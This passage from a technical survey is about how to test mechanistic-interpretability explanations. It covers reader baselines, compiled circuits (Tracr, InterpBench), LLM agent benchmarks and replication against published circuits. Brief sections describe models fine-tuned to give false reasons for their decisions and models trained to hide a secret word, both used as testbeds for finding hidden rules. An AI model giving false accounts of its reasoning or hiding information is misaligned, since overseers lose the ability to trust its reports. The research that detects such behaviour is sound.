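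The second row matters most for scoring explanations. That predictor was given the patch's location but not its contents, and it lost only 4.1 points. When Llama predicted itself, the loss was 3.4 points, from 48.6% to 45.2%. So most of the skill came without any written explanation, from the text, the patch's location, and whatever the predictor had learned in training about how patches usually turn out. If this predictor were given an explanation of the circuit and then scored 64%, the explanation would account for about four of those points.

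### What the reader already knows

When a score depends on predicting the effects of interventions, a reader may predict correctly without using the explanation. If the tester describes an intervention as "replace the *Texas* supernode with its counterpart from the Oakland prompt", any current language model can guess "Sacramento" from the description alone. Interventions with less obvious results are more informative. Without an account of the circuit, few people would guess that suppressing "capital" makes the model answer "Texas".

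*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of behaviour by having GPT-4 predict how two small language models would answer yes-or-no questions on twelve safety-related topics. Before each prediction, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, either with or without explanations. Mills and colleagues avoided questions with objectively correct answers, because an explanation could then have improved GPT-4's predictions by teaching it the subject rather than describing the model. They also withheld any explanation of the test question itself, since that could give the answer away. Averaged over all topics, none of the explanation methods led to better predictions than providing no explanations. GPT-4's predictions did improve when it received explanations that the researchers knew to be true, so the result was not simply due to an inability to use explanations.

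Later results are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation of its own answer helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a related question, and finds a benefit for every model evaluated. However, these explanations are models' accounts of their own behaviour, not of circuits. In the same type of test, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) instructs the predicting model to predict the other model's answer rather than answer the question itself. That instruction is worth copying, though it can't remove the predicting model's prior knowledge.

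Well-written explanations still need this comparison, because *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that fluent explanations were not necessarily useful for prediction. A plain template naming the most influential sentence helped considerably more. Descriptions of activations can also be unhelpful, since on some tasks they contain nothing the describing model couldn't have worked out from the input text, according to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025).

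The usual remedy is to run the reader twice and report the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this difference, with a separately trained reader for each condition. The gain depends on how predictable the network is without explanations. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), one kind of training raised a reader's accuracy without explanations from 73.0% to 78.5%, which cut the largest possible gain from 27 points to 21.5. A small gain can therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the network is easy to predict, so comparing gains between networks is risky.

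### Shuffled labels and unlabelled features

An account of the Dallas circuit mentions Texas, capitals and Austin, and a reader can infer which answers are likely from these words alone. Comparing against a reader who has no text is therefore not a sufficient control. Shuffling the labels, the control suggested earlier for translators, also helps here because it keeps the vocabulary but scrambles the claims about what each node does.

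A labelled node may also have a large effect because it is influential, whatever its label. To rule this out, the tester intervenes on unlabelled features with at least as much influence. Birardi and Paulo ran this control alongside the shuffled-label test described earlier, in which a program tried to redirect prompts about 49 other states to "Austin". In this table, "influence" means each set's total influence in the Dallas graph.

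| Features amplified | Features per attempt | Influence per attempt | States redirected | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 96.5 | 0.067 | 40 of 49 | 30.1% |
| Human labels | 4.0 | 0.014 | 38 of 49 | 26.2% |
| 10 most influential, no labels | 10 | 0.051 | 3 of 49 | 6.1% |
| 21 most influential, no labels | 21 | 0.073 | 3 of 49 | 6.1% |
| 100 most influential, no labels | 100 | 0.146 | 6 of 49 | 12.2% |
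| 200 most influential, no labels | 200 | 0.197 | 1 of 49 | 2.0% |
| Human labels, shuffled | 3.4 | 0.004 | 0 of 49 | 0% |

The count of states exaggerates the advantage of labels. With labels, the program could try seven combinations of city, state and capital features for each state, and the state counted if any one worked, whereas the unlabelled sets had no such combinations. The share of successful attempts is a fairer comparison, and labels still do much better on it. With human labels, interventions on an average of four features worked about twice as often as interventions on the 100 most influential features, even though those 100 had ten times the influence.

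Birardi and Paulo repeated the comparison with random features on three other kinds of question, searching for the best settings each time. When the question was who wrote a book, labelled features produced the intended answer in 77.8% of pairs and random ones in none. The figures were 41.7% and 7.6% for company founders, and 18.9% and 1.1% for painters' first names. With capitals included, random features suppressed the original answer more than labelled features did in three of the four domains. The test should therefore require the reader to name the new answer, because a test that only measured whether the answer changed would have favoured the random features in those three.

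The experiments also contradicted some predictions based on the usual account, including which interventions would work better. If the model goes from city to state to capital, changing the city should be enough. At one standard strength, however, changing only the city features gave the intended capital in 8.3% of pairs, while changing only the state features did so in 24.1%. Changing state and capital together worked in 43.6%, but also changing the city lowered this to the roughly 31% reported earlier. Perhaps the labelled city features are only part of how the model represents the city, or the added amplification disrupts the text.

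Individual failures can show how to correct a label. When Birardi and Paulo amplified the Kansas features, the model wrote that "Kansas is Hutchinson", naming a city in Kansas that isn't the capital. They suspect the features represent Kansas cities in general. A reader given the label "cities in Kansas" might have predicted that kind of mistake.

### Working out the gain

Suppose a tester prepares 40 interventions on a circuit like the Dallas one. Of these, 24 leave the top answer unchanged and 16 change it. The same language model predicts all 40 results under each of three conditions. These numbers are invented.

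| What the reader sees | Unchanged cases correct | Changed cases correct | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and intervention only | 22 of 24 | 4 of 16 | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| The same, plus the account with shuffled labels | 20 of 24 | 4 of 16 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| The same, plus the real account | 22 of 24 | 10 of 16 | 32 of 40 | 80% |

The explanation raised the reader's accuracy from 65% to 80%, a gain of 15 points out of a possible 35, or 43%. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 60%, which is 20 points lower than with the original labels. It was also slightly lower than with no explanation, which suggests that the reader relied on the labels and was misled by the shuffled ones.

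All of the net improvement came from cases where the answer changed, in which accuracy rose from 25% to 62.5%. Reporting these cases separately is useful because a reader can do well on the others by always predicting no change. Li and colleagues saw this when they asked an untrained Qwen3-8B how its answers would change if they removed a hint from the question. The model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It named the resulting answer correctly in 96.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same and in 10.3% of the cases where it changed.

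The tester should also check whether 40 interventions are enough. The reader faces the same interventions in each condition, so only the predictions that differ between conditions count. Suppose the real account corrected eight predictions and spoiled two, for a net gain of six. If the account had no effect and each difference were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. With 160 interventions and the same proportions, the split would be 32 to 8, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The calculation assumes that the interventions are independent, so 160 variations on the Texas swap would not be enough.

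## Checking explanations against mechanisms known in advance

Most of the networks discussed so far learned their behaviour from data, so nobody can look up their true mechanisms. Tests can refute an explanation of such a network, but they can't compare it with the right answer. To make that comparison possible, researchers choose a mechanism first and then build a network that implements it.

### From a program to a network

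The mechanism usually starts as a program in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change each position separately, as an MLP layer does. The *select* and *aggregate* operations together act as an attention head. *Select* determines which positions each position reads from, and *aggregate* averages the values at those positions.

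A three-line program is enough to compute, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second lets each position read from itself and everything before it, and the third averages the marks. On the input "c x a x" the program runs like this:

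| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | x | a | x |
| is_x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights without any training. The compiler represents the program as a graph of operations, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation into an attention or MLP block. It then assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, and writes out the weights. The compiled model for the running fraction has 14 numbers per token in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the result. The first MLP layer computes is_x, the next attention layer averages it, and the other two layers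 do nothing.

Compiled models are poor stand-ins for trained ones, so a method that does well on them could still fail on a trained model. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and no two of its variables share a direction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* adds that compiled models often have more layers than they need.

### Keeping the circuit while retraining the weights

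*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains new transformers to imitate compiled ones, in order to get more natural weights. It contains 86 models, 85 of which follow Tracr circuits. Each attention head or MLP layer in the compiled circuit has a counterpart in the same layer of the new network. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no counterpart and should play no part in the task.

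Training minimises three penalties. Let *H* be the compiled model, *N* the new network, *b* a base input, *s* a source input and *y*(*b*) the correct output for *b*:

interchange = Loss( *H*(*b*, *s*; *V*), *N*(*b*, *s*; Π(*V*)) )

strictness = Loss( *y*(*b*), *N*(*b*, *s*; *U*) )

behaviour = Loss( *y*(*b*), *N*(*b*) )

*H*(*b*, *s*; *V*) is the compiled model's output on *b* when variable *V* is set to its value on *s*. Π(*V*) is the part of the new network that should carry *V*, and *U* is a part with no counterpart in the circuit. The loss increases as its two arguments differ more.

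In one example, the base input is "c x a x" and the source input is "x x a c", whose is_x values are 1, 1, 0, 0. Copying the first MLP layer's activations from the source should change the output to 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2, and the interchange penalty applies to any other result. Copying the activations of a head outside the circuit should leave the base's own output, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, unchanged, and the strictness penalty applies if it changes. The behaviour penalty applies if the model doesn't produce that same base output when no activations are copied.

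The strictness penalty is the new part. An earlier method, interchange intervention training, used only the other two parts, so it never intervened on components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues show why this matters with a small network for 3*x* + 2. The network always gives the right answer, and the node assigned to the circuit passes every swap test, but the other nodes still do some of the calculation. In their experiments, networks trained with the earlier method often had influential components outside the intended circuit. In the 16 main models trained with the strictness penalty, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs and usually none.

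The interchange and behaviour penalties each had a weight of 1, while the weight on strictness ranged from 0.4 to 10 depending on the task. Gupta and colleagues kept training the main models until every swap in the validation data gave the right result, both inside and outside the circuit.

The resulting weights have a distribution much closer to that of ordinary trained models, and ACDC, the edge-removal method mentioned earlier, also behaves more similarly on the two. But the planted mechanism is not fully certain, because a component outside the circuit may still add a constant that the network relies on. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their activations, some components outside the circuit affected the output. In one model, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of outputs. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, though zeroing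 also puts a network in an unusual state. The objective also doesn't directly constrain how a component does its job, such as which positions an attention head attends to.

### A benchmark for written explanations

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to test methods of finding circuits and noted that it was not suited to evaluating written descriptions. Khan, Kohli and colleagues filled this gap in June 2026 with AgenticInterpBench, introduced in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* It covers 84 of InterpBench's circuits, with 163 components in total. They left out the indirect-object task because a model might recall published findings about it.

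For each component, the researchers traced the retrained part back to its variable in the RASP program, then wrote a one-sentence description and chose one of five role tags.

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | transforms each position's value separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | detects a property of a single token | MLP | 15 |
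| Aggregator | summarises several positions, for instance as a count | attention | 32 |
| Router | copies content from one position to another | attention | 11 |

An agent receives the circuit and five input-output examples. It must give a tag and a description for every component, plus a description of the whole task. Guessing the tags is easier than picking at random from the full set, because the agent knows whether each component is an MLP layer or a head. Answering "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every head would get 104 of 163 tags right, or 64%.

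Khan and colleagues' own agent, HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), works through the components one at a time. It plans what to measure, writes and runs code, and summarises the observations. From these it proposes a hypothesis, then designs an intervention to test it and declares it supported or refuted. If the hypothesis is refuted, HYVE tries again, up to three attempts in total, and keeps the last hypothesis if none is supported. It sees the five tags only after finishing all the components, so they can't influence its hypotheses.

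With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HYVE correctly labeled the first component of the running-fraction circuit an "indicator". The first MLP layer's outputs for "x" and for other tokens were about 2.65 apart, while its outputs for different non-"x" tokens were at most 0.07 apart, so HYVE hypothesized that the layer detects "x". Replacing the activation for an "x" with that for a "c" produced 97% of the expected effect, and the reverse swap produced 99%.

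The attention head is harder to describe. One HYVE description correctly stated that it collects the is_x marks into a running fraction, but added that it attends preferentially to "x" positions. In the program, the head attends equally to all positions so far. A validation plan for the same head proposed replacing its output with its average and checking whether the running fraction became less accurate. This would show that the head matters, but not whether its attention is even or selective. Inspecting the attention pattern would test that more directly. It would also be worth doing for the reference description, because retraining did not explicitly preserve the pattern.

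HYVE summarised the task correctly anyway, as the proportion of tokens so far that are equal to "x".

### Two model judges and the human raters

A program can check the tags, but the descriptions require judgment, so Khan and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judges. Each compared the agent's description of a component with the reference and scored it 0 for wrong, 1 for partly correct or 2 for correct. For the task as a whole, each judge chose only between right and wrong. The benchmark always keeps the lower of the two judges' scores, because Khan and colleagues consider it worse to credit a false claim about a mechanism than to undervalue an incomplete one.

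This rule can lower a score noticeably. The GPT judge accepted 73% of GPT-5.4's task descriptions and the Gemini judge accepted 67%, but only 63% passed both. The two judges ranked the four agents in the same order on this measure, and each accepted slightly more of its own model's descriptions than the other judge did.

Two graduate students checked the judges by rating a sample of ten tasks with 17 components, without knowing which model had written what. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. The human score in the second column is again the lower of the two.

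| What they rated | Two humans | Humans and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions (68) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Task descriptions (40) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Validation plans (68) | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The model judges are therefore reasonable substitutes for people when they have a correct reference to compare with. A larger sample from two of the agents gave similar figures. The comparison doesn't show that a model could judge a description without a reference, and an error in a reference would mislead both human and model judges. Even the human judges often disagreed about validation plans.

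### How the four models did

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The best tag score, 79%, is 15 points above what the simple guessing rule would get, and Qwen's is only three points above. The description scores are more informative than the tag scores. A quality of 0.59 means an average of about 1.2 out of 2, which could come from many partly correct descriptions or from a mixture of good and bad ones. The best agent was far from reliable on tiny networks that each perform a single task, even with the circuit already found.

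Gemini's lead over Claude on task descriptions is about seven of the 84 tasks. Gemini also led when Khan and colleagues ran each agent three times on a subset of 31 tasks, averaging 86% to Claude's 72%.

### The right task from the wrong parts

The five examples help to explain why Gemini named 83% of the tasks correctly with a description quality of only 0.59. Anyone who sees that "c x a" produces 0, 1/2, 1/3 might guess the rule without looking inside the network. HYVE's instructions encourage this by requiring the agent to give priority to the examples when they conflict with the mechanisms it has found, and to check its task description against at least two examples. The agent could therefore call the attention head a router and still get the task right by noticing that the outputs are running fractions.

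A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, illustrates the problem. Khan and colleagues gave it the same information and underlying model as HYVE, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but no fixed procedure. Each agent described about 77% of the 31 tasks correctly. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of its runs. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

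Without a baseline that sees only the examples, a correct task description is weak evidence that the component labels are correct. It would be even weaker evidence for a longer chain, where more steps could go wrong.

### Where the agents went wrong

The three stronger models rarely proposed unsupported hypotheses. A researcher rated how well each hypothesis followed from HYVE's observations, and GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 1.94 out of 2. Qwen averaged 1.41, often losing points for adding details it had not observed. On a task of flagging spam keywords, for instance, an agent saw that a few neurons made the first MLP layer strongly active. It concluded that the layer gathers features from earlier tokens, which an MLP layer can't do by itself.

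The models differed more in how they tested their hypotheses. Human raters gave GPT-5.4's validation plans an average of 1.71 out of 2, compared with 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen. The sample was small and the raters disagreed often, but the model judges ranked the four agents in the same order when they rated every plan.

GPT-5.4's good plans didn't help much, because nearly half of its code failed. Across the four models, common mistakes included using arrays of the wrong shape, miscounting positions because of the special token at the start of each input, calling library functions incorrectly, and forgetting to save the result under the required name. An agent could try running code up to five times in each stage, then had to draw a conclusion from whatever it had. Claude left the fewest components unresolved. Most of these errors are ordinary programming mistakes,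 so better helper functions might fix them even if the models understood circuits no better.

Khan and colleagues also removed parts of HYVE to see what each contributed. One version skipped the observation stage, and the other skipped validation and accepted the first hypothesis.

| Model | Quality: full | Quality: no observation | Quality: no validation | Tasks: full | Tasks: no observation | Tasks: no validation |
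|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Validation helped every model, but removing it lowered description quality by at most 0.07. An untested first guess is often about as good as the final answer on these small tasks, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent tests its claims properly. Khan and colleagues argue that nobody should accept even a correct guess as an explanation of a mechanism until an intervention supports it.

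### Ten components in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues then tried HYVE on a published circuit for sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. No program defines the roles of this circuit's components, so the researchers worked out the reference roles themselves, using interventions on 99 sums that the model always got right. The table shows five of the ten components.

| Component | Reference role | Accuracy with its output set to zero |
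|---|---|---|
| Head 21, layer 16 | carries the first number to the final token | 19% |
| Head 13, layer 15 | carries the second number there | 37% |
| Head 3, layer 15 | carries the third number there, with two backup heads | 75% |
| MLP, layer 20 | builds features that help with the sum | 74% |
| MLP, layer 31 | seems to promote the answer but is redundant | 99% |

The layer in the last row was deliberately included to mislead. Decoding its output directly into words gives a strong signal for the correct answer, so the layer looks important, but removing it shows that it isn't. Three more of the ten components also seem related to the answer but have little effect of their own.

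Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority rating counted. Of the ten components, Claude got eight right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it treated being able to read the answer from a component as proof that the component mattered. One circuit is too little to rank the models, but Gemini's result shows that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good labels elsewhere.

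Validation helped Claude correct its explanation of one of the backup heads. Claude first proposed that head 1 in layer 16 was a main carrier of the third number. Removing the head changed nothing, so Claude rejected that hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup for two others. Removing all three heads reduced accuracy more than removing only the other two, as the new hypothesis predicted.

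### Rules and secrets planted in language models

Fine-tuning can plant a known rule in an ordinary language model, but it doesn't determine which components carry out the rule. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each version receives ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and follows a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of them.

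A third of the versions learned to give the true reason for their decisions, another third learned to give a false reason based on unrelated fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. This design guards against the common mistake of crediting an interpretability tool with information the tester could have obtained by asking the model.

For each version, GPT-5.1 received ten of the model's decisions, along with the output of one tool in most conditions, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new cases. The first three columns of numbers give the share of cases in which GPT-4.1's answer matched the model's decision. The last column covers only models without explanation training and gives the F1 score for the overlap between the fields in the written rule and those in the true rule.

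| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | True reasons | False reasons | Correct fields (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

When the model had learned to answer truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise the best method was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly each field influences the decision. Its advantage was larger for identifying fields than for predicting decisions, probably because predicting decisions also requires the right thresholds. Circuit tracing, the technique behind attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit.

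This result is discouraging for circuit explanations, but it has several possible causes. The dictionaries used for tracing predate the fine-tuned models and may lack features for their rules. GPT-5.1 may also have failed to use what the graphs contained. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models store their rules as explicit trees, so the planted rule can confirm which fields matter but not whether a particular node's label is correct.

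Attribution graphs did better at finding a hidden word. In this test, a model has learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the board game Taboo, and an investigator must name the word. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) used a group of language-model agents that follow connections through the graph over several steps. The agents had written instructions and suitable tools but no special training, and they matched or beat methods that were designed for the task and don't use the graph.

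The two results are compatible. A single word may have its own feature that an agent can find by searching, while a rule such as "buy if it is red and has more than 200 horsepower" has to be pieced together. Tan and colleagues' agents could also decide where to look next, whereas GPT-5.1 received a fixed output. Finding the secret word shows that the graph contained useful information about it, but an agent could still name the right word and give a false account of how the model keeps it hidden.

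### Do such short circuits say anything about long chains?

The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have 1.94 components on average, and some have only one. If the components of each circuit formed a single line, the whole benchmark would contain only 79 links. HYVE describes how information flows between components, but the benchmark doesn't score that description. So the objection that these results provide little evidence about long chains is right about the links.

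The benchmark is more useful as evidence about individual labels. Gupta and colleagues go too far in calling InterpBench a worst-case analysis, by which they mean that a method that fails on its small models won't give faithful results on large ones. They found that their retrained models had unusually small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly on them. Relevance patching, which also relies on gradients, was the best tool in Pando.

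Natural circuits aren't always harder to label, either. On the description-quality scale, Claude's ratings come to 0.90 on Llama-3-8B and 0.58 on the benchmark, while GPT-5.4's come to 0.75 and 0.46. The scoring rules differed, since the benchmark keeps the lower of two scores and the Llama test used a majority of three. The Llama test also covered only one circuit, which may have been unusually easy to label. Still, the figures don't support the idea that benchmark scores are an upper limit.

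The Llama circuit leaves the question of long chains open because its ten components don't form a ten-step chain. Its five number-carrying heads are in two neighbouring layers and work largely in parallel, and four of the other components are redundant.

Longer programs would be a better test. In Weiss and colleagues' work, the running fraction is a building block in a program that checks whether parentheses balance, and Lindner and colleagues can compile a program for a similar task. Such programs specify both the correct arrows and the correct labels, so a benchmark built from them could score both. They would also test how HYVE's errors compound, which short circuits mostly don't. HYVE receives the roles it has already validated when it moves on to the next component, so an early mistake could influence later labels.

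## Checking explanations against published human analyses

The closest thing to an answer key for a language model trained on ordinary text is a published analysis in which researchers traced a circuit and assigned a role to each component. In replication-based scoring, evaluators give a system the same circuit, ask it what each component does, and measure how closely its answers match the published ones.

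Published analyses cover real models and often describe individual attention heads. A language model can compare an explanation with the published analysis, so the test takes little work once somebody has collected the references. Developers of research agents in other fields, including astrophysics, use similar tests. But the score measures agreement with earlier researchers, so it reflects accuracy only as far as those researchers were right.

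### Six circuits and two systems

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a test from six published analyses and then examined how far it could be trusted. The last column of the table gives the share of components in the largest published group, which is the score a system could get by describing every component as a member of that group.

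| Task | Model | Components | Published groups | Share in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect objects | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Later years | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

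In the coloured-objects task, the prompt describes several objects and asks for the colour of one. In entity tracking, the prompt lists which object is in which box and asks what one box contains.

Haklay and colleagues compared an agent with a one-shot baseline, both running on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent studies one component at a time. It can inspect attention patterns, patch activations, and decode a component's output into words. In each round it interprets the latest results, writes several hypotheses, and requests more experiments, often on prompts it writes itself. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. The baseline receives results from a fixed set of experiments on ten prompts and writes its description in a single pass. For both systems, Claude then groups the components by their descriptions.

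### What the three scores count

The judge, GPT-5, reads each description and picks the published group it fits best. Component functionality accuracy is the share of components that the judge matches to the right group. Cluster functionality accuracy uses the system's description of each group it formed:

accuracy = (1 / *m*) × Σ (correctly matched members of group *j* / all members of group *j*)

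where *m* is the number of groups the system formed. Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. It pairs the system's groups with the published ones in whatever way gives the most agreement, then reports the share of components that fall in matching groups.

In GPT-2 Small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer and head) are name movers, which copy the right name to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are negative name movers, which lower that name's score. Suppose a system groups 10.7 with the three name movers and leaves 11.10 on its own.

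| | Groups described correctly | The two descriptions exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster functionality accuracy | (3/4 + 1/1) / 2 = 87.5% | (1/4 + 0/1) / 2 = 12.5% |
| Component assignment accuracy | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |

Haklay and colleagues ran the component analysis three times for each task and the grouping five times per analysis. The agent did about as well as the one-shot baseline. Both came fairly close to the published analyses but usually didn't match them perfectly.

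A system can still score well on this test without running an experiment. In the later-years task, the four MLP layers form one published group and the eight heads form the other, so a system that guesses that heads fetch the starting year and MLP layers make the comparison would get everything right.

The judge also chooses from a short list, so it can match a description to the right group even if some of the details are wrong. In its final account, the agent correctly describes head 9.9 as promoting the name of the person who isn't acting, but adds that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of the name, which is hard to reconcile with a head that copies names. A judge would probably still choose "name mover". AgenticInterpBench is stricter, giving only partial credit to a description that combines the right main role with a false detail.

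### When the published label is doubtful

Some disagreements with the published analyses may come from errors in those analyses. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M. In the reference set that Haklay and colleagues drew from this work, head 2.6 is listed as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show this pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

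This is weaker evidence against the label than it may seem, because the examples were not indirect-object prompts, the only inputs that the account of this circuit covers. Tigges and colleagues also used lenient criteria to identify relevant heads. A head had to score above 10% on the test for its type, and ablating it had to reduce the logit difference. Labels assigned this way describe a tendency, and 42% is well above what a head would reach by attending to random tokens in a long text. Still, most readers of "previous-token head" would expect the head to attend to the previous token nearly all the time.

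The entity-tracking circuit offers a larger example. Its biggest group contains 40 "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues ran three checks on each head over 500 examples. They measured how often the head attended most to the correct object, how often its output decoded to a wrong object from the prompt, and how often replacing its activation raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 1%. Four of the 40 show how much the heads differ:

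| Head | Attends most to the correct object | Output decodes to a wrong object | Replacement helps the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. But replacing any one head helped the correct answer in at most 18% of examples, so no head regularly hurt it.

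The label comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), and four of its five authors also worked on the Pitfalls study. The earlier paper assigned roles to groups of heads, and a group can reliably fetch the right object even if many of its heads do so only some of the time. Replication-based scoring, however, turns that group's label into 40 separate answers. A system that accurately described head 14.13 as rarely attending to the correct object could therefore lose a point.

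Disagreement with a published analysis can be useful even when it lowers an explanation's score. Khan and colleagues suggest running agents on circuits that people have already studied, partly to look for mechanisms the original researchers missed. When an agent and the published analysis disagree, someone has to run further experiments to find out which is right, as Haklay and colleagues did for head 2.6.

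### The same answer by a different route

Replication-based scoring gives no credit for good experiments. While studying head 9.9, the agent tried prompts with verbs other than "gave", with three people, and with a company sending a proposal to a client. These could have shown that the head's role was broader or narrower than the original examples suggested. The one-shot baseline can't run such tests, but it gets the same score if it gives the same description.

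Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and revise hypotheses a major advantage. The scores don't show whether this ability improved its explanations. The extra experiments may have added little on these tasks, or they may have improved details that the judge ignores. A fairer comparison would ask both systems to predict what the head does on new kinds of prompts, where the agent's extra experiments ought to help.

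### What the model already knew

Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit is so well known that a language model's training data may include many descriptions of it. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. In the answer they print, Claude correctly placed all 16 heads in five of the six published groups. Its only error in those five groups was adding two extra heads to the group that detects repeated names. It left out the sixth group, the negative name movers.

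GPT-5 recalled the circuit less accurately. It correctly identified heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, but it described head 10.7 as suppressing the incorrect name, when the published finding is that it suppresses the correct one. Recall matters less for the judge, which receives the published descriptions.

The ordinary results did not make the memorisation obvious. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terminology, and its answers contained mistakes even though it knew the circuit. However, one description from the one-shot baseline used the paper's term "name mover".

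A model can also guess the right answer without having memorised it. Claude repeatedly failed to recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it proposed that some heads would link each object to its box and later heads would find the requested box and copy its contents. This proposal resembles the published account. Only a few kinds of attention head appear in the literature, so an informed guess has a good chance of matching one of the groups.

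To find out how much the systems relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

result shown = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

The experiment used α = 0 and values from 0.5 to 1. Component functionality accuracy barely fell until α passed 0.7, then dropped substantially for both systems. The drop shows that the systems relied on the results and were not just repeating the paper from memory.

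The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. On one prompt, head 9.9 gives 0.87 of its attention to the right name. With α = 0.5, that name keeps about 0.44, while the shuffle gives another 0.44 to a random token. If the shuffles differ between prompts, the false peak moves and the right name keeps reappearing, so a careful reader could recover the pattern without remembering the circuit, but a model that did remember it could also get the right answer.

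The drop doesn't prove that the systems could have explained the circuit without prior knowledge. A model might start with an answer from prior knowledge, keep it when genuine results confirm it, and abandon it when other results contradict it. The experiment also covered only the indirect-object task.

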